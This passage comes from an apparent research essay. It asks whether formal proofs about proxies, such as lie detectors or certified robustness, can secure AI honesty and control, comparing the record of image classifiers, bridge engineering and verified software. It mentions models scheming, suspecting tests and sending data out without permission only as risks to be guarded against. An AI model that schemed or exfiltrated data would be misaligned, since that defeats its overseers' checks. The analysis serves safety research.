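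By a rough calculation, the record of certified robustness in perception should move someone from 50 to about 69 percent confidence that provable proxies for vague properties generally fail to become useful. This assumes that such a record was 90 percent likely if these proxies generally fail and 40 percent likely if they don't, since many new engineering methods take more than nine years to reach products. The inputs are guesses, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that lead to near certainty.

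Other precedents point the other way. Dalrymple and colleagues mention bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers could compare the theory with the failures and correct it because everyone could see whether a bridge had fallen down. Failures of honesty aren't visible in this way. Failures of control software are, though to a lesser degree.

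For honesty and scheming, the perception record deserves more weight than a single case normally would, because the reason for choosing a proxy is the same, and doubtful labels, suspicion of tests and training pressure all make a poor proxy harder to notice. It seems about 80 percent likely that no safety argument will depend on a proof about a lie detector by the end of 2030, partly because that date is close. The record of image classifiers is nearly irrelevant to a proof that a model cannot send data out of its computer without permission. Verified software is a better comparison, and the main risks there are a missing case in the specification and a flaw in the hardware.
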